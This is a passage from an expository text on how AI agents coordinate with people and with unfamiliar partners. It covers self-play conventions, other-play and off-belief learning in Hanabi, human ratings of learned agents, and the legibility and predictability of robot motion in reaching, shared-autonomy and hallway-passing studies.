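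Pooling many people's experience makes rare failures easier to find. Suppose an agent oversteps once in 1,000 sessions. If 1,000 people each use it for 100 sessions, about 905 of them will see no failure, but the group should see about 100 failures in total. A developer can also test the agent before release, and 3,000 test sessions that resemble real use have about a 95% chance of exposing the problem.

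## Conventions that agents learn without people

An agent learns from experience, as people do, but that experience may not include interacting with people. If it trained only with copies of itself, it may have learned signals that mean nothing to anyone else.

### Why self-play produces private codes

In self-play, one program controls every player and improves by reinforcement learning, starting from more or less random moves. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Strange moves do no harm in these games and may even help by confusing the opponent.

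In a game where both players share a reward, confusing a partner lowers the score for both. But self-play doesn't penalise strange behaviour here either, because the agent trains with a copy of itself that has learned the same habits.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever. If they pull the same one, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9.

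Suppose that early in training, the program happens to pull the fourth lever 12% of the time and each of the other eight 1.0 levers 11% of the time. Pulling the fourth lever is then worth 0.12 on average, and pulling any other lever is worth at most 0.11, so training makes the program pull the fourth lever slightly more often. Its partner is a copy and changes in the same way, which makes the fourth lever worth still more. Eventually both copies always pull it and score 1.0 every time.

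This is a *convention*, a shared way of acting that works only because both partners follow it. It is arbitrary, since a second training run could just as easily settle on the seventh lever. Two agents from separate runs will choose the same lever one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the odd lever, but self-play never settles on it because an agent can score 1.0 with its own copy.

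The odd lever is the better choice for strangers because it is the only one they can both identify. It would remain the better choice at any payoff above 1/9. *Zero-shot coordination* is the task of working well with a new partner without practicing together. Researchers often test it by *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

Strangers in ordinary life can use shared knowledge to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where people would go to find a friend they had lost in New York, which they can answer by thinking of a well-known landmark. Similarly, if ten levers were numbered, both players might think of number one. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the levers have no labels. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language models on games with several equally good levers. The models need numbers to state a choice, so the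 paper shuffles the numbers separately for each player. These games test whether agents can coordinate using only the structure of the problem, which is harder than what two people with a common culture usually face.

### Hanabi

Most research on this problem uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build a pile in each colour from 1 up to 5, and scores one point for each card it places, for a maximum of 25.

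In the two-player version, each player holds five cards and can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- *Play a card.* If it is the next card needed in its colour, it goes on the pile. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.
- *Discard a card.* This earns back a hint token.
- *Give a hint.* This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens. The player names a colour or a number and points out every card of that kind in the partner's hand.

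The game ends early if the team loses all three lives. The team then scores zero under the strict rules, though some researchers let it keep its points.

A hint has a literal meaning, such as "this card is green". It can also carry a second meaning if the players share a convention. For example, if they point out a colour only when the card is ready to play, "green" also means "play it". People use conventions like this, and a new partner has some chance of guessing them because both meanings concern the same card.

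Agents trained by self-play can develop codes in which a hint's meaning is unrelated to the cards it identifies. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), hinting "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left, even if that card is red. A partner who knows the code gains a point, while a stranger learns only which cards are blue and may draw the wrong conclusion about them. As *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out, a partner who knows the code can also infer from the absence of a signal that the situation it stands for hasn't arisen. A stranger can therefore misread a turn on which the agent gives no hint.

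Two agents with different codes can misread each other's hints and make harmful moves. Hu and colleagues found a case in which one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another training run took the hint to mean "play your second card". A mistake like this can lose the team a life. The self-play agents in that study averaged 24.0 points when paired with themselves and 2.5 when paired with one another.

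### Other-play

*Other-play*, the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed, changes the partner that an agent trains with. Write *J*(π¹, π²) for the average score when the first player follows policy π¹ and the second follows π². Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest *J*. Other-play instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

Here Φ is the set of the game's *symmetries*, the ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. Each φ is one relabelling, and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after that relabelling. 𝔼 is the average over all relabellings, weighted equally. The agent therefore has to do well across the versions of its partner that differ only in arbitrary choices.

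In the lever game, the symmetries are the ways of swapping the nine 1.0 levers among themselves. Swapping one of them with the odd lever would change the payoffs, so that isn't a symmetry. If an agent pulls the odd lever with probability *q* and otherwise pulls one of the nine, its other-play score is

$$0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}.$$

The first term is the payoff when both players pull the odd lever. The second is the payoff when both pull one of the other nine, where relabelling gives them a one-in-nine chance of matching. The score is 0.11 when *q* is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when *q* is 1. In the experiment, agents trained by other-play all chose the odd lever and scored 0.9 with partners from other training runs.

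Hanabi's five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways without changing the game, but its numbers can't be swapped because a 1 must be played before a 2. During training, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colour names separately for each player in every game, so one player's "blue" hint might appear to the other as "green" in one game and "red" in the next. A code that ties blue to the leftmost card therefore stops working. The literal hint still works because both players see the same cards marked as having one colour and can match that colour to a pile.

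The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods and paired them with one another. One method also trained the agent to predict whether each of its cards was ready to play, safe to discard or neither.

| Training | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Self-play and prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
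| Self-play, other-play and prediction task | 24.1 | 22.1 |

Other-play greatly improved cross-play while barely lowering the score an agent got with itself. But the prediction task alone did slightly better than other-play alone, perhaps because it encouraged agents to rely on what they knew about their cards. Adding other-play to the prediction task gained 4.4 points, or 1.4 without the worst agent in each group.

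Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The club members averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent, though the researchers let them keep their points. On the same decks, they scored higher with the other-play agent 15 times, lower three times and the same twice. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on one Hanabi website.

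The self-play agent in that test averaged 21 points with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used to start their training, but 9 with people. Scoring well with agents trained the same way is therefore weak evidence that an agent can play well with a human.

### Where other-play fails

Other-play needs someone to supply the game's symmetries. This is easy for Hanabi's colours, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding the symmetries of an arbitrary game is a hard computational problem. If a developer misses a symmetry, the agents can still base a convention on it.

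Some codes also stay the same under every relabelling. One of the other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change this code, because every colour has the same meaning.

Other-play can also leave agents with two equally good policies that fail when paired. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game in which two players choose between two levers, see each other's choice, and then choose again. They lose a point whenever they choose differently. In the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Swapping the names of the levers doesn't affect either rule, so both score equally under other-play. But if one agent learned to repeat and the other learned to switch, they will always choose differently after a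 first-round match.

Repeating might seem more natural to a person, but other-play has no information about that. It assumes a partner who reasons about the game's symmetries in the same way. Hu and colleagues prove that if both designers use other-play, no other method that also works without shared labels can do better. The proof doesn't cover a human partner, who has probably never thought about symmetries and may have learned Hanabi from friends.

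### Off-belief learning

A code works only if the listener knows the speaker's habits. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) train an agent without this knowledge. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed, commonly known policy, π₀. It then chooses the best action, assuming that both players will follow the policy being trained, π₁, from then on.

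The usual choice for π₀ is a player who acts at random. Let *h* be the cards that the agent can't see, *o* what it has observed (including the literal content of hints), and *a* its partner's past actions. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief about the hidden cards is

$$B(h \mid o, a) \propto P(h)\,P(o \mid h)\,\pi_0(a \mid h).$$

The last term is the chance that the partner would act this way if the hidden cards were *h*. A random player is equally likely to act this way whatever the cards are, so the term is the same for every *h* and drops out. An agent told that a card is green learns the card's color, but infers nothing from its partner's decision to mention it. Hu and colleagues call a policy *grounded* if it relies only on such literal information.

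Suppose (with invented numbers) that your partner points out a green card which, judging by the cards already on view, has a 30% chance of being ready to play. If you treat the hint as random, the chance stays at 30%. If you share a convention of hinting only playable cards, it rises to 100%. If you think your partner is four times as likely to point out a playable card as an unplayable one, it rises to

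$$\frac{0.3 \times 4}{0.3 \times 4 + 0.7} = 63\%.$$

Off-belief learning starts with the first interpretation, and later versions of the agent move towards the third.

### Sharing information without a code

An agent that treats its partner's past actions as random can still tell its partner useful things. Hu and colleagues show this with a game in which Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. Alice can turn a light on or off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can then guess, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and gain half a point.

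With self-play, Alice and Bob learn to use the light and score 10. But "on" means dog in some training runs and cat in others, so agents from different runs score 10 about half the time and lose 10 the other half. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random, so guessing would score 0 on average and he would take the half point instead. Alice expects this, so using the light would score 0.5. Removing the barrier would score 10 − 5 = 5, so she does that. Agents from separate runs all do the same and score 5 together.

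An older approach, the *cognitive hierarchy*, also starts from a random player, but its first-level agent expects the partner to keep acting at random. Alice then has no reason to show Bob the pet, since she expects him to ignore it, and she ends the game for 1 point. Off-belief learning avoids this by treating only the partner's past actions as random.

In Hanabi, the researchers first train a neural network to guess an agent's own cards as if the partner had followed π₀. At each step of the agent's training, the program replaces the agent's real hand with one drawn from these guesses, simulates the partner's response, and uses the result to score the agent's action. The agent gains no reward from using a private code, because the imagined hand doesn't depend on what the code was meant to convey.

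In theory, separate training runs must all arrive at the same policy. On the last turn, the agent's belief about the hidden cards depends only on π₀, so the value of each action is fixed. The method converts these values into action probabilities with a set formula, which also settles ties. Once the policy for the last turn is fixed, only one policy is possible on the turn before it, and so on back to the first turn.

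### Bringing conventions back in steps

A grounded agent misses hints that most people would take, so Hu and colleagues repeat the process. They use the grounded agent, which they call level 1, as the new π₀ and train a level 2 agent that interprets its partner's actions as those of a level 1 agent. A level 1 agent tends to point out useful cards, so level 2 can infer that a card its partner mentions is probably useful. Level 3 interprets its partner as level 2, and so on. Conventions return, but each one is based on sensible behaviour at the level below.

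The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column gives scores with a bot that Hu and colleagues trained to imitate people, using about 241,000 games from a board game website. The self-play agents used a different kind of network, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Agent | With itself | With separately trained agents of the same kind | With the bot imitating people |
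|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

Even without conventions, level 1 agents scored nearly 21 points together. They did better than the other-play agents when paired with the imitation bot, though slightly worse when paired with their own kind. Most other-play agents had learned to rely on number hints to tell a partner what to play. This helped them with one another, but they scored only 4.1 with an agent that preferred colour hints. The imitation bot used both kinds of hint, as did agents trained at higher levels of off-belief learning.

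### Where off-belief learning fails

Off-belief learning relies on players taking turns. If they act simultaneously and only once, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play. In the lever game, it could therefore settle on any of the nine levers with a reward of 1.0.

Hu and colleagues suggest treating such a game as if one player moved first in secret. This gives a unique answer, but a poor one in the lever game. The second player assumes that the first chose at random from all ten levers. Each 1.0 lever therefore has an expected score of 0.1 and the odd lever 0.09, so the second player picks one of the nine. The first player expects this and does the same. They score about 0.11 on average, whereas other-play solves this game easily. A method can therefore make separately trained agents identical without making them good partners.

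Developers also have to choose how many levels to train. Level 4 did better than level 2 with the imitation bot but worse with an other-play agent that favoured number hints (14.5 points compared with 16.0). In the pet game, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels because small errors in rare situations grew from one level to the next. Cui and colleagues later got competitive results in Hanabi, including with a bot that imitated people, by training all the levels of a similar hierarchy at the same time.

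Off-belief agents also don't adapt to their partner during a game. Two people who misunderstand each other early in a game can often work out why and avoid the same mistake later. Hu and colleagues say that building agents that can do this will take fundamentally new methods.

### People rate their Hanabi teammates

We can't tell from an agent's scores with an imitation bot whether people want to play with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) expected people to score higher with an other-play agent than with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and to like the other-play agent more. Their 29 participants played three games with each, without knowing which was which.

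Scores with SmartBot and the other-play agent did not differ reliably (p = .709), but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. One participant said of the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Three people reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

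The 19 experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower than SmartBot, while the 10 less experienced players rated the two about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with a partner whose habits are unfamiliar. SmartBot uses conventions common among human players, so experts would already have had a mental model of it.

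Siu and colleagues concluded that even the best learned agents largely failed to convince people that they were good teammates. But the experiment tested only one learned agent and one rule-based agent. People may have disliked something specific to that learned agent, and one trained differently might have done better.

### A larger experiment

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people. Three of the agents were trained with off-belief learning (levels 1, 2 and 4). The others were an other-play agent, another learned agent called Any-Play, the rule-based SmartBot, a simpler rule-based program and an agent that moved at random. Each person played four games with each of two agents and rated them on teamwork, trust, predictability and whether each side understood the other.

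The off-belief agents were among the best rated, so people don't simply prefer hand-written rules to learned behaviour. SmartBot and the other-play agent got similar ratings. The researchers say this agrees with their earlier study, but people in that study clearly preferred SmartBot. A difference in participants may explain this. Most participants in the later study came from a university's general pool of volunteers, which probably included fewer Hanabi experts, and the less experienced players in 2021 had rated the two agents about equally.

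The later study also tested whether scores predict ratings. The correlations below exclude the random agent. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 a perfect one.

| Score | Correlation with people's rating |
|---|---|
| Agent playing with that person | 0.20 |
| Agent playing with itself | 0.17 |
| Agent playing with separately trained agents of the same kind | 0.23 |
| Agent playing with unrelated AI agents | 0.05 (could be chance) |

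An agent's scores with unrelated AI agents barely predicted whether people would like it. The other-play agent and Any-Play did best on this measure but still got low ratings. The other scores did predict ratings, but weakly. Even the points people earned with an agent explained only about 4% of the variation in their ratings of it, although the researchers paid participants more for higher scores. Similarly, in the experiments with the game Coins, people's impressions of an agent predicted their preferences better than their scores did.

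Including the random agent raises all of these correlations, to between 0.35 and 0.45 where the researchers could calculate them. People notice when a partner is very bad, but a few extra points matter much less when the partners are all competent.

The correlations for AI-only scores call for some caution because each agent had only one average score of each kind. Although the study had hundreds of ratings, it had only seven agents to compare after excluding the random one, and only five learned agents for the comparison within each kind. One unusual agent could change the result considerably. The correlation with people's own scores is more dependable because those scores varied from person to person.

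### Moves that look senseless

To find which moves put people off, Siu and colleagues also gave participants a button to press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. When participants pressed it after an agent played a card, 43% of the time the agent should have known the card would fail. When they pressed it after a discard, 13% of the time the agent should have known the card was playable. Agents rarely made either move when they played with one another, so people seem to have noticed these mistakes and objected to them.

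Discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often goes with an estimated drop of 9 points in the teamwork rating, which has a maximum of 35. But apart from the random agent, no agent did this more than about 0.5% of the time, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data. Senseless plays don't explain why the other-play agent did badly either. It played cards known to be unplayable about 1.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the level 4 off-belief agent, and the rate of such plays didn't reliably predict ratings across agents.

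A better explanation may be how the agents interpret hints. An off-belief agent starts from the literal meaning and adds inferences that follow from helpful behaviour, as a person might with a new partner. An other-play agent can still attach a hidden meaning to a hint, or ignore what a person meant by one. The experiment didn't test this directly, but researchers could do so by changing only how a single agent responds to hints and checking whether its ratings change.

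### Comparing agents with a human teammate

The most recent study seems at first to add support for the 2021 conclusion. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire on how cooperative a partner seems, with statements such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The 94 students who tested it each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the person 4.1 on average, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4.

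Rainbow had trained with Piers as its partner, rather than by other-play or off-belief learning, so it could easily have learned habits that suited only Piers. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) found in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* that most agents trained this way played well only with their training partners, though one training partner led to a much more general policy. Rainbow's low rating therefore confirms that people dislike some learned agents, but it isn't evidence against the methods designed to avoid private codes.

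Piers's ratings came surprisingly close to the human partner's, with a gap of 0.23 standard deviations. Before asking for the ratings, Attig and colleagues told the students whether their partner had been a person or a machine, which may account for part of the gap. An off-belief agent might do as well as Piers or better. Researchers could measure how close one comes to a human teammate by adding it to this experiment and collecting the ratings before revealing who had been playing.

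## Predictable behaviour and legible behaviour

A hint in Hanabi is meant to inform a partner. Most actions have some other purpose, but people still learn from them. When a robot arm starts to move across a table, for example, the person opposite guesses which object it will pick up and reaches for a different one.

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa described two ways in which a movement can make sense to someone watching:

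- *Predictability* is how closely a movement matches what an observer expects who already knows the goal. The observer reasons from the goal to the action.
- *Legibility* is how quickly and surely an observer can infer the goal from the movement so far. The observer reasons from the action to the goal.

Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot arm is about to pick up the left one. A straight reach is predictable, but someone who doesn't know which cup the arm will pick up can't tell until the hand is nearly there. If the arm first swings out to the left, that person can tell sooner, but someone who already knew the goal may wonder why the arm didn't reach straight for the cup.

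### An observer who expects efficiency

To plan either kind of movement, an agent needs an *observer model*, a mathematical stand-in for the person's mental model. Dragan and colleagues assumed an observer who expects the agent to act efficiently. Such an observer can infer the agent's goal by working out which goal would make its actions efficient. Researchers call this *inverse planning*.

Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, set out the calculation. Suppose an agent starts at *S* and moves along a path ξ to *Q*. The path so far has a cost *C*(ξ), such as its length. Let *D*(*Q*, *G*) be the lowest possible cost of getting from *Q* to a goal *G*. An agent heading for *G* could have spent only *D*(*S*, *G*) in total, but it will now spend at least *C*(ξ) + *D*(*Q*, *G*). The difference is wasted effort, and the more effort a path wastes,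 the less likely the observer thinks it is:

$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto e^{-[\,C(\xi) + D(Q,G) - D(S,G)\,]}.$$

Predictable motion makes this probability high for the agent's actual goal. Legible motion makes the reverse probability high, which follows from Bayes' rule. The cost so far is the same whatever the goal is, so it cancels out:

$$P(G \mid \xi) = \frac{P(G)\, e^{D(S,G) - D(Q,G)}}{\sum_{G'} P(G')\, e^{D(S,G') - D(Q,G')}}.$$

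The exponent is the agent's progress towards a goal, so the observer favours goals that the agent has moved closer to. In this model, the observer's belief depends only on where the agent is now, not on how it got there.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) and there are two equally likely goals, A at (3, 4) and B at (−3, 4). The cost of a path is its length, and each goal is 5 units away. The agent is going to A and has moved one unit.

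If it moved straight towards A, it is now 4 units from A and 4.82 from B. It has made 1 unit of progress towards A and 0.18 towards B, so the observer gives A a probability of *e*<sup>1</sup>/(*e*<sup>1</sup> + *e*<sup>0.18</sup>), or 0.69. If it moved sideways to (1, 0), it is 4.47 units from A and 5.66 from B, and the probability of A is 0.77. The table compares these with two other first moves. The last column shows how likely each move would seem, relative to the straight path, if the observer already knew that the goal was A.

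| First unit of movement | Probability of A | Length of whole path to A | Likelihood if the goal is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards A | 0.69 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Sideways, to (1, 0) | 0.77 | 5.47 | 0.62 |
| Straight ahead, to (0, 1) | 0.50 | 5.24 | 0.78 |
| Straight towards B | 0.31 | 5.82 | 0.44 |

Moving sideways makes the path to A 9% longer, so it is less predictable than moving straight towards A. It is more legible because it would lengthen the path to B even more, by 1.66 units rather than 0.47. Predictability and legibility conflict whenever the best way to rule out other goals is a detour.

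To score a whole movement lasting a time *T*, Yammanuru and colleagues average the probability of the true goal over time and give more weight to early moments:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(G \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\,(T - t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T - t)\,dt}.$$

At a constant speed, the straight path to A scores 0.77 and the path that starts sideways scores 0.81. The gain is small because both paths make the goal obvious well before they end.

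The efficient path is sometimes also the more legible one. If B were at (−3, −4), directly behind the agent, moving one unit straight towards A would give A a probability of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for moving one unit sideways.

### Guessing a robot's goal

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) describes how the 2013 study tested these ideas. People with no other task watched the first part of recorded reaching movements, guessed the robot's goal and rated their confidence. A movement counted as more legible if it led to earlier and more confident correct guesses.

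Dragan, Bauman and colleagues studied people and robots working together in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015). Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues cite that study in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) to support the claim that legible motion makes collaboration safer and more efficient.

A more recent experiment measured the benefit in *shared autonomy*, where a person steers a robot arm while the arm infers their goal and helps them reach it. Engineers develop such systems mainly for people with motor impairments. The user can't see which goal the arm has inferred, so they may keep steering when they could let go, or notice a wrong guess too late.

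Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, made the arm's help legible. At each moment, the arm weighs how close a movement *a* would bring it to the inferred goal θ against a legibility score:

$$L(a) = \log \pi(a \mid \theta) - \log \max_{\theta' \neq \theta} \pi(a \mid \theta').$$

Here π(*a* | θ) is the probability that a person heading for θ would make that movement. The score is positive if the movement fits the inferred goal better than it fits any other goal. The arm can calculate the score 30 times a second because it considers one step at a time instead of the whole path.

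Liu and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation in which 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets. Halfway through each trial, the researchers paused the game and asked which target the program had inferred. Participants answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary help (guessing would give 50%), 96% with moderately legible help and 99% with highly legible help.

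They then had 15 people use a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible help reduced the effort people put into steering by 27% but lengthened the average trial from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. People also rated the arm's behaviour more intuitive, 8.3 out of 10 compared with 5.1.

The researchers chose targets that made a straight path ambiguous, so the benefit should be smaller when objects are further apart. They didn't directly test what happens when the arm is confident about the wrong target. Legible motion should expose the mistake sooner, but this arm also takes more control as its confidence rises, so the user might have to struggle against it.

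In the simulation, people found the strongest legibility setting the most intuitive but rated it no higher as a collaborator than the moderate one. Some said it was too assertive.

### Correcting a robot

Early information about a robot's goal helps only if people have a use for it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could take hold of the arm and redirect it whenever they expected a mistake. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its 64 attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the rest. It moved predictably, legibly or misleadingly, with 10 people in each combination of success rate and movement type.

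The researchers expected legible movement to help people judge when a correction was necessary, but it made no significant difference. The robot's competence did:

| | Less competent robot | More competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people failed to correct | 11% | 3% |
| Successful attempts that people corrected needlessly | 2% | 10% |

Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to trust the competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people instead hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The less competent robot needed correcting in 48 of its 64 attempts, but tiredness can't explain why people missed its mistakes, because they missed more in the first half of the experiment than in the second.

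With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect of legibility. The task also gave legible movement little chance to help. With the less competent robot, people who saw legible or predictable movement waited until only about 4% of the robot's path remained before stepping in. By then, almost any movement reveals its goal. In half of the failures, the arm was aiming for the table close to the correct hole, and an early swing to one side does little to distinguish two destinations so close together.

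### Clutter

The observer in the formula considers only the goals the designer has listed. Suppose the worked example has a third possible goal, C, at (5, 0). If the agent moves one unit straight towards A, the observer gives A a probability of 0.48. If it moves sideways to (1, 0), the probability of A is 0.34 and C becomes the most likely goal at 0.55. The sideways move therefore makes the agent's goal less clear than the direct move does, although it made the goal clearer when there were only two objects. If the designer has left C off the list, the agent will still calculate that moving sideways is better.

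In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could guess which object a robot arm was reaching for on tables with 5 and 20 objects. The 40 participants watched the arm reach and stop along the way, and ranked their five best guesses each time. The researchers compared their own planner, in which the target attracts the arm and the other objects repel it, with one by Bodden and colleagues that had performed best of ten legibility methods in simulated scenes with three objects.

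Participants' first guesses were further from the correct object on the cluttered table with both planners (p < .0001). Some of this is inevitable with four times as many objects to choose from, but that doesn't affect a comparison between planners on the same table. The planners did about equally well with 5 objects, but the new one did better with 20, so a test on a tidy table can't show which planner will work better on a cluttered one.

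Many participants said that sharp turns and sudden stops confused them, and many recommended straight lines. The stops were part of the test, but the turns came from the planner. An agent that exaggerates its movements can therefore surprise the people it is supposed to inform, and the legibility formula doesn't penalize this. When Yammanuru and colleagues let their program keep improving a path's legibility score, the path became increasingly extreme.

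Designers can limit the problem by also rewarding efficiency, as Liu and colleagues did. They can also replace the hand-made observer with one based on data. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue that assuming the robot and the observer share a cost function is convenient but restrictive. They propose collecting movements that people would make or approve of, and using these examples to fit a model of what people expect. When the robot is in use, the model would give less weight to movements that lead people to intervene.

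This would let designers measure predictability without guessing what people count as efficient. But interventions are an imperfect measure of predictability. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people corrected good attempts by a competent robot five times as often as good attempts by a poor one. If a model treated every correction as a sign of unexpected movement, its results would partly reflect what people thought of the robot's competence.

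### Passing a robot in a hallway

A goal can be something other than a place, such as the side on which a robot will pass a pedestrian in a hallway. The pedestrian can usually tell which end the robot is heading for, but also needs to know the side. Goyal and colleagues tested five ways of controlling a robot in a hallway 2 metres wide. The 45 participants walked back and forth to put stickers on boards at either end, and in each trial the robot came the other way.

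Two of the robots adapted to the side the person seemed to prefer. One compared the person's path with possible routes. The other, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever way the two were already starting to pass each other. A third robot chose a side at random and kept to it. A fourth made its destination legible, which in a hallway means driving straight. The last avoided collisions without trying to be legible.

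| What the robot made legible | Competence rating (out of 9) | Seconds between clearing the path and passing | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side (Social Momentum) | 5.75 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Side, adapting to the person | 5.66 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Side, chosen at random | 5.05 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 9% |

The third column shows how early the person and the robot were on course to pass each other comfortably, measured as time before their closest point. With robots that made their passing side legible, this happened about a second earlier than with the others, and people changed their walking speed less abruptly. Only the adaptive robots got higher competence ratings than the robot that signalled nothing.

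Goyal and colleagues conclude that a robot in a hallway should signal how it will pass rather than where it is going. But moving to one side also gets the robot out of the way. The time in the third column depends on how both the robot and the person move, so the robot can improve it by stepping aside even if the person hasn't noticed.

The robot that chose its side at random helps rule out another explanation, that people liked robots that kept to the customary side. It kept to that side only about half the time and still did better than the robot that signalled nothing. But it too did more of the avoiding. A clearer test would hide the first part of the robot's approach from some participants. The robot would clear the path equally early for everyone, so any remaining difference would come from what people saw.

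Participants' own judgements don't settle the matter. Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, and the answers didn't differ reliably between robots. But participants could have taken the question to be about the robot's destination, which was never in much doubt.

### Distracted observers

An observer looking at a phone will learn less from a robot's movement. Goyal and colleagues model this by dividing all costs by a number λ, which is larger for less attentive observers. In the original example with two goals, setting λ to 3 lowers the probability of A from 0.69 to 0.57 after a straight step, and from 0.77 to 0.60 after a sideways one. As λ grows, both probabilities approach 0.50.

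In a second study, another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. With Social Momentum, the path cleared 2.35 seconds before the person and the robot passed each other, compared with 1.78 seconds for the other adaptive robot and 0.81 for the one that signalled nothing. People again changed speed less abruptly around the Social Momentum robot than around the one that signalled nothing, but their ratings of the robots no longer differed reliably.

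Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may respond to movement at the edge of their vision without consciously working out what the robot intends. The robot may also help people by stepping aside, whether or not they are paying attention. If people benefited mainly from legibility, we would expect the benefit to shrink when they are distracted, but the study found no sign of this.

### Legible policies

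Some agents, such as a cleaning robot that prefers certain floors, have no single destination. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) extends legibility to these agents by considering which policy an observer would infer, rather than which destination. Its observer model has the same structure as the agent's own decision-making, so the agent can use a rough copy of itself to estimate how an observer will interpret an action.

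In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), its estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. Persiani and Hellström add a term for legibility:

$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha \log P(\pi \mid s,a).$$

*P*(π | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the observer would assign to the agent's actual policy after seeing the action, and α sets how much weight this probability gets. The agent becomes less likely to choose actions that are also typical of other policies.

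They tested this in simulated tunnels containing obstacles and patches of several colours. Each policy's task was to get through while walking on one colour as much as possible. With the legibility term, an agent assigned red avoided the other colours. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 increased the legibility score from 0.30 to 0.44 and lowered the share of runs that got through without hitting an obstacle from 99% to 96%. Raising α to 5 increased the score only a little further, to 0.51, and lowered the success rate to 87%.

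Those legibility scores measure how clear the agent's behaviour is to its own mirror. Persiani and Hellström don't report testing whether people could recognise the policies. With a mirror, the designer doesn't have to invent an observer, but the method works only if people reason as the agent does. The players who struggled with WordBot's hints clearly didn't reason as WordBot did.

### Legible plans

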